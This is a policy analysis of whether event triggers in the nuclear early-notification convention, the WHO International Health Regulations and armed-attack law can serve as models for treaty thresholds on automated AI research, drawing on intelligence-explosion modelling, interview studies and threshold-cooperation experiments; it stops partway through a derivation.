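# Why event triggers in nuclear and health treaties transfer poorly to AI capability thresholds

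## Treaty triggers, AI research automation and the claim to be tested

An event trigger is a treaty clause that makes a duty apply once a described event has happened or is likely to happen. For example, states may owe one another a warning, information or help when a reactor leaks, a dangerous disease spreads or an army crosses a border. Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) use a similar design, with duties that would begin once AI systems do a given share, or a given kind, of the research that produces better AI systems. The claim to be tested is that this design is poorly suited to the automation of AI research. A leak or an invasion usually has a beginning that outsiders can see, whereas AI research is automated gradually, and the companies automating it take most of the measurements and could hide a good deal of it. If that is right, a clause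 copied from the older treaties would need changes before anyone could rely on it.

### The seven parts of a trigger

A treaty can state a trigger in one sentence, but its drafters have to settle seven separate matters, knowingly or not. The same seven matters arise in designing an office fire alarm.

| Part | What it settles | In the fire alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger fact | What must be true in the world | A fire in the building |
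| Observer | Who or what detects it | A smoke detector on the ceiling |
| Notifier | Who passes the news on | The panel that rings the bells and signals the fire station |
| Decider | Who rules that the fact holds | The fire warden, who checks the floor and confirms a fire |
| Clock | How quickly each step must follow | Everyone out within a few minutes |
| Consequence | What people must now do | Staff leave, a fire crew comes |
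| Reset | When the duty ends | The fire officer declares the building safe |

The determination is the decider's formal ruling. Many buildings evacuate without one, as soon as a detector sets off the fire alarm. This saves time but causes some false alarms, which is acceptable when each one takes people outside for ten minutes. Few governments would accept false alarms that halted a national industry, so the choice of decider matters a great deal in a treaty with consequences that serious.

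The detector responds to smoke, which is a proxy for fire but can also come from burnt toast. A proxy is a quantity that is easier to check than the one that matters.

Drafters can easily neglect the reset. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mainly deal with early withdrawal by a single state. The survey does not cover agreements on nuclear accidents or outbreaks, so it is only suggestive about those. Finke wants a condition for relaxing limits on AI to be accurate, meaning that it tracks the real level of risk, and verifiable, meaning that nobody can dispute when it holds. These two aims generally conflict, and drafters face the same difficulty when they choose the fact that starts the duty.

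### What AI research automation is

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI research and development (R&D). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this work in four stages. Researchers first choose ideas to test, such as a technique that might raise performance or an explanation for a model's odd behaviour. They then design experiments, which in practice means writing and debugging code and putting together datasets. Next, they run the experiments. This can be as simple as starting the code, but a large experiment needs many machines at once and someone to watch for failures and step in. Finally, they analyse the results and use them to choose the next ideas.

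AI systems already contribute to more than one of these stages. Coding agents have made large gains at the design stage. In some tests, AI systems have beaten human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would score better on a benchmark (a standard test). They also help with analysis by drawing charts and finding patterns across runs. Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI systems oversee large training runs.

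Automation also comes in degrees, from a researcher asking a chatbot for hypotheses to a team of artificial researchers handling the whole process, and some stages can be automated before others. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Fifteen of them distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Such differences between stages are a problem for any clause based on the "share" of research that is automated. A laboratory in which AI writes all the code and people choose all the experiments could count as almost fully automated or barely automated, depending on how much weight the choice of experiments gets.

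The reason anyone wants a treaty about this is the possibility of a feedback loop. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, use "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, the workforce builds better AI systems, and these enlarge it again. In their model, software quality $A$ grows with research labour $E$ according to

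$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ captures the returns to extra labour and $\beta$ captures how much harder new ideas become to find. Once AI does all the research, better software supplies proportionally more labour, so $E = kA$, and the growth rate of $A$ becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress then speeds up if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1 and fades if it is below.

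Central estimates of $r$ for three fields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. With averaged values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after roughly a year and a half. These numbers are shaky because the model leaves out shortages of computing power and data, and because the 90% interval for $r$ reaches below 1 in two of the three fields. Even if the figures are off, the acceleration matters for a trigger, because a time limit that suits the pace of progress at the start could be much too long a year later.

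### Capability thresholds and the wish to bind states

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability or use at which a developer or state must take further measures. A model may be able to run a research project without anyone having used it to do so. Tests provide evidence of what a model can do, but most evidence of how it is used is in the developer's own records.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls such levels tripwires and proposes criteria for a good one. The capability should have a plausible route to very large harm, which he takes to mean a nontrivial chance of damage above $100 billion or a substantial chance of damage above $10 billion. The safeguards should be hard enough to need advance work, since easier ones could be put in place now. The description should be clear enough to guide the hardest test that anyone could practically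 run. The capability should also be one that might emerge fairly soon. One of his six candidates is the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. He calls the list a sketch and says that further analysis may undermine the case for any item on it.

Tripwires are one half of an if-then commitment, which Karnofsky explained in an earlier primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. If a model has a specified capability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. For example, if a model could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, consumers must have no easy way to get that help from it. People who think the capability is imminent can sign up alongside people who think it will never come, because the second group expects to do little more than testing. The primer also allows for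 a buffer between a danger line, which developers must not pass unprepared, and a lower action line, where tests show that the capability is near and duties start, so that there is time to prepare. By the end of 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published voluntary frameworks along these lines. Karnofsky noted that regulators could enforce them.

A conditional AI treaty would apply the idea at the level of states. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose that any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power should face audits of the model, of the developer's information security and of its governance. Computing power is thus a proxy that triggers scrutiny, while the decision to act rests with a network of public AI safety institutes, which would oversee the audits and could pause development if they judged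 the risk unacceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have no waiting period. It would restrict research that contributes to frontier AI (the most capable general systems) until conditions are no longer catastrophically dangerous, though it would reach these restrictions in stages, starting with transparency measures.

Scholefield and colleagues collect three reasons from the literature for involving states: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance takes several countries; the harms would cross borders; and competing states may skimp on safety. Chan, Winter and colleagues add that an intelligence explosion would move too fast for normal policymaking, so governments should prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in, which is more or less how a trigger works. *How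 International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats the warnings of company leaders as grounds for urgent international legal work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that policymakers specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks and, past that level, give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. They are not certain that the benefits of such pacing outweigh the drawbacks.

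In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading American AI companies asked the US government to support an international mechanism for a coordinated slowdown, without asking for an immediate pause. A Greek trade report on their statement, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026), notes that a working scheme would have to specify which development triggers the slowdown, who certifies compliance and when the limits end. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield's *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits.

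### The argument in premises

Stated in full, the argument against copying treaty triggers has five premises.

1. Treaty triggers work because the trigger fact is discrete. It has an onset, and before the onset it had not happened.
2. They work because parties other than the one responsible can observe the trigger fact.
3. AI research automation is continuous.
4. Developers do most of the measuring of it.
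5. Those who carry it out can conceal it.

Therefore the design of treaty triggers does not transfer unchanged to AI research automation.

The claim needs the word "unchanged" because a new trigger might still work. If all five premises are true, AI research automation lacks discreteness and outside observation, the two features that made the older triggers work, but something else might serve the same purpose.

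Premise 3 treats automation as a standing condition, one that continues without a clear onset or end. Recent figures look consistent with this. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI did 26% of the company's research work while people supervised only at a high level, up from 1% in March, and it would be odd to name one week in which automation "occurred". Seventeen of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed described a gradual passage from assistant to autonomous developer, but not everyone expected gradual change, and one spoke of a "quantum leap". A steady rise in automation could also produce a sudden jump in its effects, in which case drafters might attach the trigger to the jump. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to be able to detect the onset of an intelligence explosion, but concede in a note that pinning one down precisely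 is "tricky" and a matter for future work.

The main evidence for premises 4 and 5 is where the work happens. Companies use their research systems internally first, much of the data exists only inside those companies, and Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 20 people gave a clear view on whether laboratories would release models capable of AI research. Half expected the laboratories to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release. But "internal" there generally meant withheld from the public, not necessarily from government agencies or their inspectors. Some interviewees also thought that leaks and a culture of boasting would reveal capabilities. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that governments can constrain frontier development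 in ways that can be verified and independently audited. On that view, governments could change the arrangement in premise 4 by sending in auditors, and premise 5 holds only as long as they don't.

Premises 1 and 2 are contested, and the argument depends on them more than their familiar examples suggest. An epidemic grows case by case until somebody decides that it counts as an emergency. Lawyers dispute how grave a use of force must be before it amounts to an armed attack. The operators of a damaged reactor will often know about a leak before any foreign government does, and may have reasons to keep quiet. Even with a fire alarm, smoke thickens gradually and the manufacturer picks the density that sets it off. If the older triggers also depend on lines that somebody drew across a gradual process, then continuity is an old problem in treaty design, and the case against copying those triggers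 has to rest mostly on who does the measuring and what they can hide.

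## How the nuclear accident, disease and armed attack triggers work

The best way to check whether treaty triggers depend on discrete facts is to read the clauses themselves. The rules on nuclear accidents, outbreaks and armed attacks differ most in who makes the determination. Nobody makes one after a nuclear accident, while a single official makes it for the whole world during an outbreak. Under the law on armed attack, each state decides for itself, and a court may disagree years later.

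### A nuclear accident

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in Vienna on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Its final clauses required the consent of only three states for it to enter into force (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986), and it did so a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including Euratom and three United Nations agencies.

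Under Article 1, a state's duties begin when all of these conditions hold:

- An accident has happened at a facility or in an activity that belongs to the state, or to people or companies under its jurisdiction or control.
- The facility or activity is of a listed type. The list covers reactors "wherever located", fuel plants, waste sites, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioisotopes for medicine, farming, industry and research, and radioisotope power sources in space. It has no entry for nuclear weapons.
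- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape.
- The release has crossed a border, or may do so, and could matter for radiological safety in another state.

The accident itself normally has a time and a place. The last two conditions call for judgement, because the Convention doesn't specify how much radioactivity must escape, how likely the escape must be or what dose to people abroad would count as significant. If a reactor loses its cooling while the wind is blowing towards a border, the state may already owe its neighbours a warning, even though the fuel is intact and nothing has leaked, depending on what its engineers expect to happen next. Basing the duty on a forecast makes its start less definite than waiting for a leak would, but gives the neighbours time to prepare.

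The Convention does not make anyone responsible for detecting accidents. Its only provision on monitoring, Article 8, covers states that have no nuclear activities of their own but border a non-party with an active nuclear programme. Such a state can ask the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to study whether a radiation monitoring system would be feasible. In practice, the plant's operator and the national regulator usually know about an accident first, although foreign monitoring stations sometimes detect a release before anyone has reported it, as happened with Chernobyl.

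Article 2 requires the state responsible for the facility to notify the IAEA and the states that are or may be affected "forthwith", giving the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident. It must then "promptly" send any information that would help those states limit the harm. Article 2 does not define either term in hours.

The information listed in Article 5 includes the facility, the known or assumed cause, the quantity, composition and probable chemical form of the release, current and forecast weather, environmental monitoring results, any protective measures off the site and how the release will probably behave over time. It also includes the effective height of the release, which affects how far the material will drift before it comes down. The state has to provide only the information it has at the time, so gaps in its knowledge don't excuse silence. It must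 also send updates until the emergency ends, which is the closest the Convention comes to a reset.

Article 7 requires each state to name a contact point that is available continuously, because a duty to notify "forthwith" means little if nobody answers the phone at night. The IAEA must have one too, and it keeps a list of the states' contact points.

The Convention leaves the state that had the accident to apply the Article 1 test itself. Under Article 4, the IAEA passes on notifications to its members, the parties, other states that may be affected and relevant international organisations, and supplies the fuller data to those that request them. The text does not empower it to declare that an accident has happened or that a state should have reported one. If another party thinks the state applied the test wrongly, the two must first consult. Either can take the dispute to arbitration or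 the International Court of Justice only if it remains unsettled after a year, when the radioactive cloud is long gone. A state can also opt out of both procedures when it joins.

Article 3 also allows states to notify others of nuclear accidents that fall outside Article 1, so a government that doubts whether its accident meets the test can send a warning without conceding that it had to. A state that triggers the Convention must warn, send data and answer questions. It does not have to shut a reactor or pay anyone, so an unnecessary warning causes it some embarrassment and perhaps worries buyers of its farm exports. Because a false alarm does so little harm, the drafters could do without a formal ruling on whether an accident meets the test.

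### An outbreak: when a state must notify

The International Health Regulations are binding rules that the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2005, two years after SARS, a dangerous new respiratory disease, spread rapidly between countries. The previous version covered cholera, plague and yellow fever. Because a list of known diseases cannot include one that nobody has seen before, the new Regulations apply to any event that may constitute a "public health emergency of international concern", including chemical and radiation incidents.

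National officials assess such events with a decision instrument, in effect a flow chart, in Annex 2. As Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues explain in *Global Public Health Security* (2007), they answer four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

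A state must notify WHO within 24 hours if the answers to two of the questions are yes. Rodier and colleagues list four diseases for which a single case requires notification, without going through the questions: smallpox, polio from the wild virus, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype. A state must always assess cases of cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, but it has to report them only if the answers require it.

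The 24 hours run from the state's assessment of the information, not from the first case or the first report to a ministry. Annex 1 of the Regulations addresses the earlier delay by requiring states to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. There is also a delay after the assessment. Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012), in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, surveyed 133 national focal points, the offices that each state must keep available at all times to communicate with WHO. Of those who answered the question, 89% considered the 24-hour limit reasonable, but 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify. From a list of possible concerns about early contact with WHO's offices, 28% chose unnecessary media attention and 18% chose unnecessary trade or travel restrictions.

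*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested how well the four questions pick out the right events, treating Annex 2 like a medical screening test. One investigator took 175 past events from a published list of emerging infections, working backwards from the most recent, and applied the questions using only what people knew at the time. Three outside experts, who saw neither the investigator's answers nor one another's, then judged with hindsight whether each event had been serious, been unusual, spread between countries and led to travel or trade restrictions. An event counted as truly of international concern if their combined scores supported at least two of these statements.

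| | Of international concern, according to the experts | Not of international concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 2 requires notice | 44 | 80 | 124 |
| Annex 2 does not require notice | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 129 | 175 |

The instrument identified 44 of the 46 important events (a sensitivity of 95.6%), but it correctly excluded only 38% of the unimportant ones (its specificity). Its positive predictive value, the share of notifications that turned out to be important, was 35.8% according to the paper, although 44 of 124 notifications is closer to 35.5%.

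The investigator's answers matched the experts' judgments in hindsight for only 49.7% of events on the seriousness question and 58.3% on unusualness, compared with 81.1% on international spread and 96% on travel or trade restrictions. Spread and restrictions leave records that people can check later, while officials have no agreed scale for "serious". The 96% may overstate how well the restrictions question works, because restrictions are probably rare, in which case "no" would nearly always be right. Officials seem to have noticed the problem, since half of the focal points surveyed by Anema and colleagues said that incidence thresholds for particular diseases would make Annex 2 easier to use.

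The exercise was artificial. Real officials would probably raise fewer false alarms, since they would discard obviously minor events before applying the four questions. They might also miss more events, because Edelstein and colleagues could not reproduce the political and economic reasons for not reporting. The experts used the same four criteria with the benefit of hindsight, so their verdicts are not an independent measure of danger. Still, the general pattern agrees with an earlier WHO workshop on ten events, which found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 55%.

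Edelstein and colleagues accept the false alarms because missing a dangerous outbreak is much worse than sending an unnecessary message, and because states send few messages. They warn that the low specificity would become a problem if states sent more. It is unclear how often states use the instrument. In the survey, 77% of focal points said they always or usually did, but an official assessment that Edelstein and colleagues quote found little evidence of frequent or routine use. The survey figure may well be too high, because it relies on officials' own accounts of whether they follow the rules.

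Article 9 lets WHO take account of reports from other sources without waiting for the state concerned to notify it. Other states must, as far as practicable, pass on evidence of exported cases or contaminated goods within 24 hours of receiving it. Before acting on such reports, WHO must ask the state concerned for verification, and Article 10 gives that state 24 hours to send an initial reply and whatever information it has on the event. If the state turns down WHO's offer to collaborate, WHO can inform other governments. Under the 2024 amendments, WHO "should" do so where the risk is large enough, whereas the earlier text said it "may" (WHO, *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, 2024). A state can still conceal an outbreak for a time, but WHO no longer depends on that state to learn of it.

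### An outbreak: who declares the emergency

A state that notifies WHO is reporting only that an event may be an emergency. Under Article 12, WHO's Director-General separately determines whether it is one. If the Director-General believes that an emergency is occurring, he or she consults the state where it is happening. If they agree, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency. The state can present its case to the committee but cannot ask for a postponement to do so. Under Article 49, the Director-General then makes the final determination.

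The Regulations define an emergency in a slightly circular way, as "an extraordinary event which is determined", under their own procedure, to put other states at risk through the international spread of disease and potentially to need a coordinated response. An outbreak, however dangerous, is therefore not legally an emergency until the Director-General determines that it is. The Director-General must consider, among other things, the Annex 2 instrument, the scientific evidence and the committee's advice. The Regulations don't specify how to weigh these factors or set a threshold number of cases.

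The events of January 2020 show how much room this leaves for judgement. China first officially reported the outbreak of what became COVID-19 on 31 December 2019. The Emergency Committee, whose fifteen members included a Chinese expert, met on 22 and 23 January but did not reach a consensus, and the Director-General declared no emergency. It met again on 30 January, and this time he did. Jee, who sat on the committee, attributes the change to new evidence that people were infecting one another outside China (*WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*, 2020). By 30 January, WHO had confirmed cases in five of its six regions.

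The facts did change during that week, but the Regulations do not require transmission in a second country before a declaration. A committee that gave more weight to the risk of spread could have advised a declaration on 23 January without misreading any rule. Jee also writes that a declaration requires a consensus of the committee. The members may have seen their task that way, but Article 49 does not require consensus. In 2022 the Director-General declared mpox an emergency although the committee had not recommended it, which was the first such declaration according to *From PHEIC to PHECs* (Evaborhene, 2026).

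The wait for a determination has varied a great deal between outbreaks. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* (Katz, 2009) reports that Mexican authorities began discussing unusual respiratory infections with WHO's regional office on 11 April 2009, the United States notified WHO of two cases of the new influenza on 18 April, and the Director-General declared an emergency on 25 April. The declaration for Ebola in West Africa took much longer. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* (Siedner, Gostin and colleagues, 2015) dates the start of that epidemic to December 2013. Guinea reported 49 cases in March 2014, and the declaration came in August, when there were about 1,100 cases.

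Siedner and colleagues think the delay probably slowed the global response, and they partly blame criteria that emphasise spread across borders. They also acknowledge that declaring an emergency early can weaken a fragile government, misdirect scarce money and provoke border closures that hinder the response. They propose a graded system in which the Director-General could declare a lower level of emergency for a dangerous but local outbreak.

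The 2024 amendments added a level above the existing one, called a "pandemic emergency". This is an emergency of international concern from a communicable disease that also meets four conditions. It has spread widely within and between several states, it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, it causes substantial social or economic disruption, and it needs a rapid and coordinated response across whole governments and societies. For the first three, a high risk is enough. The Director-General also makes this determination, after finding that an ordinary emergency exists. The new level has a definition, whereas Jee points out that the Director-General had no exact criteria for calling COVID-19 a "pandemic" on 11 March 2020. During the negotiations, states rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below the existing threshold, which would have been closer to what Siedner and colleagues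 wanted. The amendments took effect for most states in September 2025. Eleven states, including the United States, rejected them, seven of them because their parliaments had not yet given approval.

A declaration has mild legal consequences for states. The Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers, but the Regulations define these as non-binding advice. WHO can offer help to the affected country, and since the amendments it must work to remove barriers to vaccines, tests and other health products. The heavier consequences often come from other governments acting on their own. In 2009, as Katz recounts, some countries advised against travel to North America, stopped buying American pork or quarantined North American visitors, none of which WHO had recommended. A government deciding whether to report an outbreak has to consider those reactions as well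 as the official ones.

The Regulations have an explicit procedure for resetting the trigger, unlike the arms and environmental treaties in Finke's survey. Temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The emergency ends when the Director-General, after consulting the states concerned and taking the committee's advice, finds that it no longer meets the definition. An emergency can last for years. The polio emergency that WHO declared in 2014 was still in force when Jee wrote in March 2020.

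### An armed attack

The United Nations Charter bans the use of force between states, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". An armed attack on a NATO member in Europe or North America also triggers Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which treats it as an attack on all members and requires each to assist the victim.

Neither treaty defines an armed attack. This hardly matters in a clear case. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the Security Council referred to "the armed attack by Iraq against Kuwait" in Resolution 661. The hard part is deciding how small an attack can be and still count.

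In 1986, the International Court of Justice considered what counts as an armed attack when it ruled on Nicaragua's case against the United States. The American government had armed and trained the contra rebels and laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours. It claimed to be acting in collective self-defence, chiefly of El Salvador, whose own rebels it accused Nicaragua of supplying. The Court held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that lesser uses are illegal but do not give rise to a right of self-defence. Sending irregular fighters across a border is an armed attack if the "scale and effects" of the operation would have made it one, rather than a mere frontier incident, had regular troops carried it out. Supplying rebels with weapons is not an armed attack. The Court did not say how many fighters or deaths an armed attack requires.

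The United States has long rejected this distinction and holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence. A high threshold keeps a border skirmish from justifying a war, but it also leaves the victim of repeated small attacks without a lawful military response and gives the attacker a reason to keep them small.

The victim state makes the first determination that an armed attack has occurred. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held that collective self-defence requires the victim itself to declare that it has suffered an armed attack and to ask for help. Any state that acts in self-defence must immediately report its measures to the Security Council. The right to self-defence lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace, and a permanent member can veto those measures. Judges may review the whole matter afterwards, sometimes many years later. In 2003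 the Court ruled on American strikes against Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988.

NATO's members first invoked Article 5 after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The next day, they agreed that the article would apply if the attack had been directed from abroad. They confirmed that it had on 2 October, after American officials briefed them on the evidence. The time of the attack was known to the minute, but the determination took three weeks because it depended on who was responsible. Article 5 then required each ally to take only "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include armed force.

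Cyber operations make the test harder to apply. An intruder may be inside a power grid's control system for months before doing any damage, so the attack could plausibly date from the entry, the first damage or the victim's discovery of it. The effects may also be purely economic. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of international law and cyber operations by experts invited by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, uses the scale and effects test. Its experts accepted that an operation that killed people or did serious physical damage could qualify as an armed attack. They disagreed about one that crashed a major stock exchange, and about Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, although the damage there was physical.

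A series of small attacks raises a similar problem. In the oil platforms case, the Court found that several incidents taken together did not amount to an armed attack. It gave no rule for adding incidents up, and it did not rule out that the mining of a single warship might be enough. NATO's leaders stated in 2021 that significant malicious cyber activities might, in some circumstances, cumulatively amount to an armed attack, and that they would decide case by case. If twenty intrusions amount to an armed attack only when taken together, no single intrusion fixes the date on which the attack "occurs", so the date depends on when the victim decides that the total is enough.

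### How far the trigger facts are discrete

| Part | Nuclear accident | Outbreak | Armed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fact | An accident with an actual or likely release that could matter in another state | For notice: two yes answers, or one case of a listed disease. For an emergency: an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk and may need a joint response | A use of force of sufficient scale and effects |
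| Observer | Nobody named; in practice the operator and the regulator | National health surveillance, with outside reports as a supplement | Nobody named; in practice the victim |
| Notifier | The state responsible for the facility | The national focal point | The state acting in self-defence, which reports its measures to the Security Council |
| Decider | Nobody | WHO's Director-General, after hearing the Emergency Committee | The victim, then each ally; the Security Council or a court may follow |
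| Clock | "Forthwith" for the warning, "promptly" for the data | 24 hours from assessment to notice; 48 hours for the Director-General and the state to agree | "Immediately" for the report, "forthwith" for NATO assistance |
| Consequence | Warn, send data, answer questions | Non-binding recommendations and help from WHO | A right to use force; for NATO members, a duty to assist |
| Reset | None stated; updates continue until the emergency ends | The Director-General ends the emergency; recommendations expire after three months unless extended | The Security Council takes the necessary measures |

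According to Premise 1, treaty triggers work because the trigger fact is discrete. The underlying events are largely discrete. Engineers can usually say when a reactor failed, and nobody disputes the day Iraq invaded Kuwait. Outbreaks are less clear-cut. Epidemiologists often identify the first cases only afterwards, as they did with Ebola in Guinea, but they can usually date the start approximately.

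The premise is much less accurate as a description of the legal finding, because the date of the occurrence doesn't settle when a duty begins in any of the three systems. Somebody has to judge whether a nuclear accident could matter abroad, whether an outbreak is extraordinary, or whether an attack is grave enough. Two of the triggers can also apply before any harm has happened, because the drafters included likely releases and potential emergencies.

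The short list of diseases for which one case requires notice comes closest to a fully discrete trigger. A laboratory either confirms smallpox or it doesn't, and no official has to judge how serious the case is. This works because governments decided in advance that any case of smallpox matters. They could do so only for diseases they already knew about. For everything else they relied on four questions, and the investigator in the validity study answered two of them little better than chance.

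A discrete event still helps by giving decision-makers an agreed object to argue about. The committee members who disagreed on 23 January 2020 were all assessing the same outbreak and differed over whether it was yet an emergency. In September 2001, NATO's members were all considering the same attack and waiting to learn who had directed it. The armed attack trigger is least reliable for slow cyber intrusions and accumulated small attacks, because states may not agree even on what the event is or when it began.

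## Discrete events and continuous change

A burst pipe and rising damp can ruin the same wall. The owner can usually name the evening the pipe burst, since the wall was dry until then, but nobody can say when the damp began, because the wall was already slightly damp last year and is somewhat damper now.

For the purposes of a trigger, a discrete event has two features. People who knew all the facts would agree on when it began, within a margin that is short compared with the treaty's deadlines. The situation afterwards also differs in kind from the situation before, so the difference does not depend on where somebody set a threshold. A standing condition has neither feature. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to harms such as the psychological effects of chatbots on some of their users, which continue at a low level across a large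 population, with no single incident to isolate and no point at which they end.

Drafters can always give an ongoing condition a start date by choosing a number, because any quantity that rises past a number does so at some moment. In many countries, for example, a person legally becomes an adult at midnight on their eighteenth birthday, although nothing about them changes overnight. Age limits work because everyone accepts the figure, public records show the date of birth, and nobody can hurry or hide a birthday. A threshold for AI research automation would similarly require people to agree on where to set it and to trust the record that shows when a laboratory has crossed it.

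### Continuous change can be fast

A change is continuous if it has no breaks, however fast it happens. A car that reaches 100 kilometres an hour in five seconds still passes through every speed in between. Similarly, in the intelligence explosion model that Chan, Winter and colleagues use, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half with no break in the curve.

The share of code that AI writes is a rough example of continuous change. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than 25% of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Later company statements put the share at 50%, then 75%. By Anthropic's count, its model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its software before February 2025, and over 80% in May 2026.

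Google's three figures are readings from one rising line, though announcing them separately may make them look like three events. An observer who took a reading once a year could easily mistake steady growth for a jump. This matters for a treaty whose members meet annually, because Anthropic's share could have gone from negligible to dominant between one meeting and the meeting two years later.

If Anthropic's rise had been even, it would have been about five percentage points a month, and a treaty line at 50% would have come into force roughly two months before a line at 60%. Nothing in particular would have happened inside the company at either point, so nobody could have shown that a negotiator who preferred 60% was wrong, and that negotiator would have delayed the treaty line by two months.

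The figures are weak evidence about research as a whole. Google's count covers code for all its products, most of which have little to do with AI development, and writing code is only one part of an experiment. The two companies may also count differently. A share of code also cannot exceed 100%, so it becomes less informative just when the remaining human contribution matters most. The figures do support the narrower claim in Premise 3, that automation of at least this part of the work has advanced without an obvious starting point.

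### Why a sharp line helps states cooperate

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that rivals who distrust each other, and may not even be talking, manage to observe the same limit by settling on options that stand out. When he asked people where they would go to meet somebody in New York without having arranged a place, a majority chose Grand Central Station. It was no better than other places, but each person could expect the other to think of it. Economists now call such an option a focal point.

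Limits in war work similarly, according to Schelling. Both armies can understand "no gas" without discussion. "Some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom, and each army will tend to answer them in its own favour. A breach of a conspicuous limit is also conspicuous. The first gas shell shows both sides that the limit no longer holds, whereas an army that fires slightly more than its quota can blame a counting error.

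The two obvious thresholds for AI research automation are no automation and full automation. Laboratories have already passed the first, and the second may come too late to be a useful trigger. A round number such as 50% stands out a little, but the parties would still have to define what it is a percentage of.

Two experiments tested a closely related question, whether people cooperate to avoid a danger when they don't know exactly where it begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at a German university into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15, partly out of a separate €20 that they could not spend. Before buying, the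 players announced a target for the group and a pledge for themselves, neither of them binding.

When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight groups out of ten reached it. Most players bought 15 chips, an equal share and an obvious focal point. When they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded, a result not significantly different from the first. When they knew the loss but knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, cooperation broke down and every group failed. Players proposed an average target of about 166 chips, but their groups bought only about 77 on average.

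The follow-up experiment, which Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) describe in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how uncertain the threshold was. The reasoning behind it is simple arithmetic. Suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range that is $R$ chips wide. Within that range, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by $1/R$ and so saves the buyer an expected $15/R$ euros. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05, or €0.95 net. A selfish player who expects the others to do their part will therefore buy it only if

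$$\frac{15}{R} \geq 0.95, \quad \text{that is, if } R \leq 15.8$$

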